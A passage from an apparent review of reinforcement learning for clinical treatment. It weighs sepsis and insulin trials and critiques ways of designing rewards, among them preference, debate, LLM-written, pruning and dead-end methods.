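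Confounding seems the most likely explanation for the gap between OVISS and VASSPR. A modest hidden factor would be enough to produce it, and confounding also accounts for why agreement with a stricter protocol appeared to save lives too. The reward may explain why the policy recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients, but not why patients survived more often when their doctors' decisions matched the policy's. Timing vasopressin to the individual patient could still be beneficial. Testing that would take a trial in which some patients' doctors receive the policy's recommendations and others' do not, and the case for running one is weaker than it was before VASSPR.

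### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

Trials have also tested treatments that resemble the AI Clinician's advice, which was to give less fluid and use vasopressors more often than doctors did. The CLOVERS trial enrolled 1,563 adults at 60 US medical centres, according to VUMC (2023), the university medical centre where some of its investigators work. One group got restricted fluids and early vasopressors, and the other got more fluid and vasopressors later. Over the first 24 hours, the restricted group received about two litres less fluid. About 59% of that group received a vasopressor, compared with 37% of the other.

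By day 90, 14.0% of the restricted group and 14.9% of the liberal group had died before going home. The difference could be due to chance, as the 95% interval ran from 4.4 percentage points fewer deaths in the restricted group to 2.6 points more. Moving all patients toward the AI Clinician's recommendations would probably have made little difference to survival in these hospitals, and it would not have been clearly dangerous.

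ARISE FLUIDS, published in June 2026, tested nearly the same question in 1,000 emergency patients, who followed their assigned strategy for six to 24 hours. Morgenstern (2026) describes the trial as comparing fluid restriction and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. Neither strategy had a clear advantage on the main outcome, days alive and out of hospital by day 90.

An intensive care doctor commenting on McMaster Optimal Aging objected that this outcome "hides" a higher death rate in the early-vasopressor group at both 28 and 90 days, though the difference was not statistically significant. Like ventilator-free days, the measure can improve when survivors recover faster, even if more patients die. Another commentator there suggested that early, unrestricted fluid might offer a substantially better chance of survival, but the trial is too small to support that. With 500 patients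 in each group and a death rate of, say, 15%, chance alone could easily produce a gap of four percentage points in either direction.

The comparison with the AI Clinician is looser than the one between OVISS and VASSPR. Both fluid trials began in the first hours of emergency care, while the AI Clinician was trained on data from intensive care patients, many of whom had already received litres of fluid. Its advice also differed across its 750 states, and for some patients it would have recommended more fluid than doctors gave. The trials test the average direction of its advice, which its developers emphasised when arguing for earlier low-dose vasopressors, but they do not test the policy itself.

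### Tests of the learning systems themselves

A hospital can run a policy in shadow mode before anyone acts on its advice. The software receives live data and records what it would recommend, but doctors don't see the recommendations. This can reveal missing measurements, delays and dangerous recommendations. Like an evaluation on old records, it can't show whether patients would do better, because their treatment doesn't change.

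Even with a good reward, a policy can give the wrong advice when it lacks the data it needs. In *Challenges with Reinforcement Learning Model Transportability for Sepsis Treatment in Emergency Care*, Peter Nauka and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a sepsis policy moves to a new setting. An intensive care policy relies on regular laboratory results and a history of previous doses. When the woman with pneumonia reaches the emergency department, she may have one blood pressure reading and no lactate result. If the software fills the gaps with typical values, it places her in a state built from patients who were sicker or had already been treated for a day, and its advice may be wrong for her.

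Researchers can also study how doctors respond to advice without putting patients at risk. Myura Nagendran and colleagues (2023), from the group behind the AI Clinician, showed 86 intensive care doctors patient cases on a computer and asked them to choose doses of two drugs. Seeing an AI's suggestion changed the doses they chose. Adding a simple explanation made no further difference, and doctors who thought the explanations were more useful were no more likely to be influenced by them. So a hospital can't assume that doctors will reject a policy's mistaken suggestions, and an explanation may not help them do so.

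Testing on real patients has gone furthest for insulin programs. In *Optimized Glycemic Control of Type 2 Diabetes with Reinforcement Learning*, Guangyu Wang and colleagues (2023) built RL-DITR, a system for people in hospital with type 2 diabetes. One part is a model, trained on records, that predicts how a patient's glucose will respond to insulin. The other part uses that model to learn which doses earn the most reward, based on glucose. After comparing the system's doses with those of doctors, the team used it to treat 16 patients. Their average daily glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L (about 200 to 155 mg/dL), and none had severe hypoglycaemia.

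Without a control group, it's hard to say how much of that fall was due to the program. People admitted with high glucose usually improve in hospital, where staff manage their meals and adjust their insulin every day. Sixteen patients are also too few to rule out a rare but dangerous dose. Even if the risk of severe hypoglycaemia were one in ten, there would be about a 19% chance that none of the 16 patients had it.

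High-fat meals and exercise after eating make insulin dosing difficult in type 1 diabetes, because fat delays the rise in glucose and exercise can lower it quickly. Adnan Jafar and colleagues (2024) tested a program that adjusted each person's mealtime doses for these situations over several weeks, using that person's earlier results. By the end of the 16-week study of 15 adults, glucose rose less after high-fat meals and dropped less after exercise. This study had no separate control group either, so practice and closer attention to diet may have contributed to the improvement.

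Both teams measured glucose, which was also what their programs were trained to control. Such a trial can usefully show that a program does in a person what it did in a simulator, but it can't show that the reward was right. If a glucose target were too low for older patients with heart disease, as it was in ACCORD, the program would hit the target and the trial would count as a success. Avoiding low glucose after exercise is the exception, because a severe low directly harms the patient.

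Measuring the effect on patient outcomes requires far larger trials. Researchers have compared VentPilot only with past care, and no sepsis policy has evidence comparable to VASSPR's. VASSPR showed that such a trial is practical. It enrolled almost 4,000 people in 18 months by building the treatment rule into the hospitals' ordinary electronic orders and taking most of its data from routine records. Intermountain Health, which ran the trial, is already using the same system for further trials, according to Europa Press. A hospital group could test a learned policy in much the same way, replacing the fixed threshold with the policy's advice.

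## How can a clinical reward be specified better?

A trial like VASSPR takes years and compares only two strategies, so researchers need ways to improve a reward before a policy reaches patients. Some researchers learn the reward from doctors' decisions or notes instead of writing it by hand. Others use software to write or screen it. A more modest approach is to keep a simple survival reward and limit which treatments the policy may choose.

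### Inferring the reward from doctors' decisions

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make recorded decisions the best ones. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied it to weaning and sedation, using treatment courses that they presumed to be optimal. That presumption is risky. Before the ARMA trial, doctors traditionally gave large breaths, and a program that took their choices as optimal would have inferred a reward that favours large breaths.

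Even perfect decisions don't identify a single reward. Riachi and colleagues call inferring one an ill-posed problem, because the same policy can be optimal under many rewards. Suppose doctors start norepinephrine whenever mean blood pressure falls below 65 mmHg. They might be aiming for a normal blood pressure, for survival or for compliance with a protocol, and the records fit all three. The difference would matter if the program could also give 546C88, the drug that raised both blood pressure and deaths, because a blood-pressure reward would favour it but a survival reward would not.

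In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) learn a reward without assuming that every decision was good. They first use a rule to pick out bad decisions. In one version, a decision gets a point for each sign of deterioration that follows it: a rise in SOFA, a rise in lactate to above 2 mmol/L, or a fall in mean blood pressure to below 65 mmHg. A decision counts as bad if it gets more points than the average for similar patients. They then train one policy to copy the bad decisions and another to copy the rest, and make a third from an even mixture of the two. The learned reward has to rank the good policy first, the mixture second and the bad policy last.

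On sepsis records, the final policy had an estimated mortality of 11.9%, compared with 21.4% under doctors' treatment. This estimate is unreliable because the team converted returns into mortality much as *DeepEN* did. It is also based on the equivalent of 860 treatment steps out of 37,915.

The rule brings back the surrogates that a learned reward was supposed to replace, and severity of illness can distort it. In the imaginary state with 120 patients, the treated group contains far more severely ill people, who deteriorate more often, so the rule would probably mark treatment as the bad decision.

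### Preferences from discharge summaries

Doctors also record what they think of a patient's recovery. Tan and colleagues used these accounts in CN-PR (Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards), published in April 2026. A language model reads each discharge summary and scores the hospital stay from 1 to 5. Deaths score 1 or 2, survival with severe lasting damage scores 3, and good recovery scores 5. The team then trained a reward model on pairs of patients, so that the patient with the better score would tend to have the higher total reward, $R$:

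$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i} + e^{R_j}}$$

If the totals differ by 2, the model predicts an 88% chance that the higher one belongs to the better stay. Pairs count more in training when their scores are further apart and when both summaries contain a lot of information about sepsis treatment.

Three clinicians also scored 150 of the summaries, and the language model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other (0.910 and 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement). The learned reward correlated more strongly than a survival reward with days free of organ support, a measure of recovery (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with deaths (−0.57 compared with −0.64). Retraining the reward on scores shuffled among patients nearly eliminated these correlations, so the summaries did contain real information.

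Some of that information is about the patient rather than the treatment. The scoring instructions give a 1 for a sudden death that might have been preventable and a 2 for a slow, expected death, such as one from advanced cancer. A patient's cancer can therefore raise the score, even though the fluid and vasopressor doses did not cause the cancer.

The reward model also takes the dose as an input, so confounding by severity can bias the reward itself. If sicker patients get higher doses and worse summaries, the model can learn to penalise high doses. It did penalise them in patients with SOFA scores below 5. This penalty may be clinically appropriate, since such patients rarely need much treatment, but it would also appear if the patients given high doses were sicker than their scores suggested.

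### Rewarding decisions that are easier to justify

*Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* adds a reward for treatments that can be supported with evidence from the patient's record. At each step, the policy being trained proposes one treatment and an ordinary sepsis policy proposes another. Two other programs take turns selecting measurements from the record, three each, to support the competing treatments. A judge model receives only those six of the 44 measurements and chooses between the treatments. The policy being trained gains 5 points if its treatment is chosen and loses 5 if the other one is. The full reward combines this debate reward with the usual one for survival and SOFA.

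The judge picked the correct treatment 65% of the time when it saw six random measurements, and nearly 90% of the time when a trained program selected all six to support that treatment. A better test lets an opponent select half of the evidence to mislead the judge. In that test, accuracy stayed at about 85% with programs trained by debate, but fell to 38% with a program trained without an opponent.

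However, "correct" here means whatever the doctor did. No person judged the debates. To build its training data, the study paired each recorded treatment with a random alternative and assumed that a human judge would always prefer the recorded one. The debate reward is therefore a complicated way to reward imitating doctors, and before the ARMA trial it would have favored large breaths. The study also supports its policies by showing that mortality was lowest when doses matched the recommendations, but Gottesman and colleagues had reproduced that pattern with random doses.

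### Rewards written by a language model

In *medR*, from February 2026, a language model writes the reward as computer code. It first selects the important measurements by majority vote over repeated runs, and clinicians check the selection. It then writes several candidate rewards, all built on a health potential:

$$\Phi(s_t, t) = \delta(t)\sum_f \omega_f\, S_f\, U_f$$

For each measurement $f$, $S_f$ is higher when the value is closer to healthy, $U_f$ shrinks as the reading gets older, and $\omega_f$ is a weight. The factor $\delta(t)$ shrinks with time to discourage long stays. The reward is the change in potential over a step minus a cost for the treatment:

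$$r_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}, t+1) - \Phi(s_t, t) - \lambda\, C(a_t)$$

Software then picks the candidate that best balances three tests: whether its total reward follows patient outcomes, whether it avoids relying on old readings, and whether it favours improvement with little treatment. As printed, the outcome measure in the first test gives credit for survival and for every step at which SOFA stays close to its starting value, so a patient whose score improves from 10 to 4 would lose credit.

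In sepsis, the resulting policy scored −12.4 under weighted importance sampling, compared with −54.5 for doctors and −45.3 for a policy trained on survival alone. A policy trained on a plain SOFA reward scored almost as well, at −13.1, with an overlapping confidence interval. For dialysis dosing, the policies trained on the new reward and on survival scored nearly the same (−34.7 and −35.0), and each confidence interval was more than 30 points wide. These scores are based on a separate reward written by a different language model, so a policy trained for survival could score badly without causing more deaths.

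The shrinking potential may not force the program to stabilise patients early, although its designers argue that it does. Changes in potential cancel out over a stay, so two patients who start out alike and finish a 72-hour record in the same condition get the same total from these terms, even if one stabilised two days sooner.

The shrinking potential could also make an early death score well, because the reward has no separate term for death. Suppose health runs from 0 to 1 and the potential halves every day. A patient who dies at hour 10 with a last health score of 0.5 would finish with a potential of about 0.37, higher than the 0.125 for a patient who has fully recovered at hour 72. Whether the real code has this fault depends on how fast its potential shrinks.

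### Keeping only rewards that the records can evaluate

Prasad, who led the 2017 study of weaning from the ventilator, later returned to the problem from the other direction. Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, ask which rewards lead to policies that past records can evaluate. A reward is *admissible* if the best policy under it passes two tests:

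$$\frac{V_b}{1+\varepsilon} \le \hat V \le \frac{V_b}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad V_{\text{low}} \ge (1-\Delta)\,\hat V$$

Here $\hat V$ is the policy's estimated return, $V_b$ is the doctors' return and $V_{\text{low}}$ is a lower confidence limit. The first test keeps the policy's performance near the doctors', and the second rejects estimates that are too uncertain. If a designer's weights fail, an algorithm searches for the closest weights that pass.

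The weaning reward penalized long ventilation, putting the tube back in, and unstable vital signs off the ventilator. With a penalty for long ventilation alone, the policy's effective sample size was 2.0. The algorithm moved 18% of the weight to the other two penalties, and the effective sample size rose to 13.3, but 13 admissions are still very little evidence. The limits were also loose. With $\varepsilon$ and $\Delta$ both at 0.9 and positive returns, a policy's return could be anywhere from half to ten times the doctors' return, and the lower limit could be a tenth of the estimate.

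A reward that is easy to evaluate isn't necessarily good. Doctors tend to wean cautiously, so the records contain the most evidence about cautious policies, and the admissible weights clustered on the penalty for instability off the ventilator. Even if earlier weaning were better for patients, a reward that favored it would be unlikely to count as admissible.

A simulated HIV treatment task had a known true reward, with weights of −0.1 on the amount of virus and 0.5 on the white blood cells that fight it. Starting from −0.33 and 0.33, the algorithm reached −0.11 and 0.57, close to the true weights. But under limits strict enough to allow only three sets of weights, two of the three put a positive weight on the virus, which would reward treatments for increasing it.

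### Pruning treatments before optimising survival

A surrogate that is too crude to identify the best treatment may still help to rule out bad ones. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* uses lactate and SOFA only for that purpose:

1. Estimate separate returns for 90-day survival and for changes in SOFA and lactate.
2. Draw many random sets of weights for these returns and, for each set, pick a treatment that scores well.
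3. Remove treatments that never come up.
4. Train a policy on survival alone, choosing from the treatments that remain.

With pruning, designers don't have to decide how much weight lactate should get relative to survival. In a sepsis simulator, raising the weight on intermediate rewards from 0.1 to 1 lowered an ordinary program's return from 2 to −8, while the pruned program's return hardly changed as the weights varied.

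On hospital records, the best pruned policy had an estimated value of 66, compared with 51.9 for doctors, but the standard error was 19. That policy used the strictest pruning, which left an average of four of the 25 treatments and removed the doctors' choice about half the time. Milder pruning left about 12 treatments and kept 83% of the doctors' choices, but the estimated value fell to 41.

Pruning can do harm if the surrogates share a fault, because the survival reward can't bring back a treatment that pruning has removed. Starting epinephrine can raise both lactate and SOFA without harming the patient, so it could score badly under most sets of weights. The program also tended to remove combinations of little fluid with a high vasopressor dose, which the study calls incoherent. CLOVERS tested a milder version of that approach (restricted fluid with earlier vasopressors) and found no clear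 difference in deaths.

### Identifying treatments to avoid

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, do not try to find the best treatment at all. They define a *dead end* as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatments follow. Let $P_D(s,a)$ be the chance that treatment $a$ in state $s$ leads to a dead end, and $F_D(s,a)$ the chance that it leads to immediate death. A policy $\pi$ is secure if, for every level of risk $\lambda$,

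$$P_D(s,a) + F_D(s,a) \ge \lambda \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s,a) \le 1 - \lambda$$

A treatment with an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead end should therefore be chosen no more than 20% of the time.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, but a very simple reward makes it possible to learn a safe limit. The program receives −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best achievable return after a treatment, $Q_D^*$, is then minus the lowest possible chance of death:

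$$-Q_D^* = P_D + F_D + M_D$$

The last term is the chance that the patient avoids a dead end at this step but dies later despite the best care. A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D^*$ is −1 for every treatment, and any policy that obeys $\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a)$ is secure. If a treatment has a 30% chance of leading to a dead end, a 5% chance of immediate death and a 10% chance of later death despite the best care, this rule limits the probability of choosing it to 55%.

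These limits can be impossible to meet. At a dead end, every treatment has a limit of zero, but the doctor still has to do something, even if that is only comfort care. If there are two treatments and their lowest death risks are 60% and 70%, the limits are 40% and 30%, which add up to only 70% instead of the required 100%. In practice, Fatemi and colleagues used the estimates to raise warnings. They also trained a second network, with a reward of +1 for survival, to confirm the first network's warnings.

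The warnings were tested on 2,942 sepsis patients, of whom 282 died. A day before death, the system flagged 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Two days before death, it classed 2.7% of those who died as already in a dead end, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%. Survivors far outnumbered the patients who died, so even a rate this low can make many of the dead-end classifications wrong. If the rates apply to all the test patients, the system classed roughly eight patients who died and five who survived as being in a dead end.

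A red flag meant an estimated death risk above about 25%, so even the safest available treatment for a very sick patient could raise one. More dangerously, if doctors in the records always withdrew treatment from patients in a certain state, all of those patients died, and the program can learn that the state is a dead end. Its warning could then encourage other doctors to give up on similar patients. Fatemi and colleagues say that nobody should use the system on its own to deny a patient treatment.

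### Hard limits, imitation and abstention

A penalty can discourage a dangerous decision, but a large enough gain elsewhere in the reward can outweigh it. The guideline penalty in *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* is a third of the gap between the rewards for survival and death. Before clipping, the program would therefore still break a guideline if it expected this to raise the chance of survival by more than 33 percentage points. A hard limit prevents this by removing the option.

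In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Zhang and Mi (2026) combined both methods. They penalised breaches of four guideline-based rules during training, then added a filter that checks each treatment before use. Breaches fell from 22.9% of decisions to 0.4%. The filter changed about 21% of the policy's decisions, so the policy had not learned to follow the rules without it. Before filtering, survival was 78.4% on the ICU-Sepsis benchmark. Alif and colleagues found that random treatment can do as well on this benchmark, so the figure is weak evidence of the policy's quality.

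Hard limits help only if the rules behind them are sound. Guidelines recommended tight glucose control before NICE-SUGAR, so a filter based on them would have enforced the strategy that led to more deaths. Limits on dose changes can also cause harm. Letting a vasopressor dose change by only one level per time step would prevent the sudden jumps that Jia and colleagues counted. But if the woman with pneumonia suddenly collapsed, she would not reach the highest level until 12 hours after the first increase. Shorter time steps would reduce that delay.

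Keeping a policy close to doctors' practice limits it without the need for written rules. *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing* (Yu, Ren and Dong, 2020) adds a short-term supervised goal to the long-term reward to keep patients stable during treatment. Imitation usually leaves the program less room to improve on doctors. In the pruning study, the comparison policy closest to the doctors matched 43% of their decisions and had an estimated value of 51, almost the same as the doctors' own.

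A program can also abstain, giving no advice where it has too few similar patients to learn from. The doctor's own choice then stands, so more patients' treatment matches the policy and the remaining advice is easier to evaluate. In the earlier example, only one patient in 262,144 matched the policy at all 18 decisions. Abstaining at 15 of them would raise that share to one in eight.

It is hard to decide how much data is enough. The AI Clinician required five examples of a transition, but reliably distinguishing 20% mortality from 25% takes about 1,100 patients per treatment, even in a randomised comparison. With a threshold that high, the program could give no advice on most rare treatments, including many that only the sickest patients receive. A minimum number of patients also doesn't detect confounding. The imaginary state has 48 treated and 72 untreated patients, so it would meet a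 minimum of 40 for each group, and the program would still advise against a treatment that works.

### Checks that do not reuse the reward

Most of the headline results for these remedies come from off-policy evaluation with a reward that the researchers chose. A remedy can then look successful because the evaluation shares its assumptions. Several of the studies also include a check that avoids at least part of this circularity:

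| Study | Independent check | Weakness of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Days free of organ support; clinicians' scores for 150 summaries | Summaries often describe organ support |
| *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* | Estimated survival under a policy trained only on debate rewards | Estimate comes from hospital records |
| *medR* | Whether deaths fall as the total reward rises | Healthier patients score better under any treatment |
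| Prasad and colleagues | HIV simulator with a known true reward | Simulated doctors learned from that same reward |
| *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* | Survival in a sepsis simulator | Simulator defines death by abnormal vital signs |
| Fatemi and colleagues | Doctors' notes on individual patients | Covers only a few patients |

Simulators provide the clearest evidence, because researchers can run a policy and see what happens, but they can make a remedy look better than it is. In the pruning study's simulator, a patient dies when three or more vital signs become abnormal, so an intermediate reward for normal vital signs is almost a reward for survival. In real patients, lactate is much less closely tied to survival. The HIV test is also an easy one for admissible rewards, because its simulated doctors had learned from the true reward and departed from it only through random variation.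 A simulator's official score can also be a surrogate. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* scores sepsis policies on a smoothed SOFA, so a policy can score well without saving more simulated lives.

Tan and colleagues chose outcomes outside the reward to avoid circularity, because they reasoned that estimated returns are not comparable when each policy has a different reward. But days free of organ support are only partly independent of the reward, because the language model is instructed to consider vasopressors, ventilation and dialysis when scoring. Discharge destination is even less independent, since the instructions include how to interpret it.

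In a repeat of the comparison on 4,404 patients in Amsterdam, the associations were weaker, but CN-PR still had the strongest link with recovery. This makes a quirk of the Boston records a less likely explanation. It does not rule out confounding by severity, because sicker patients receive higher doses in Amsterdam too.
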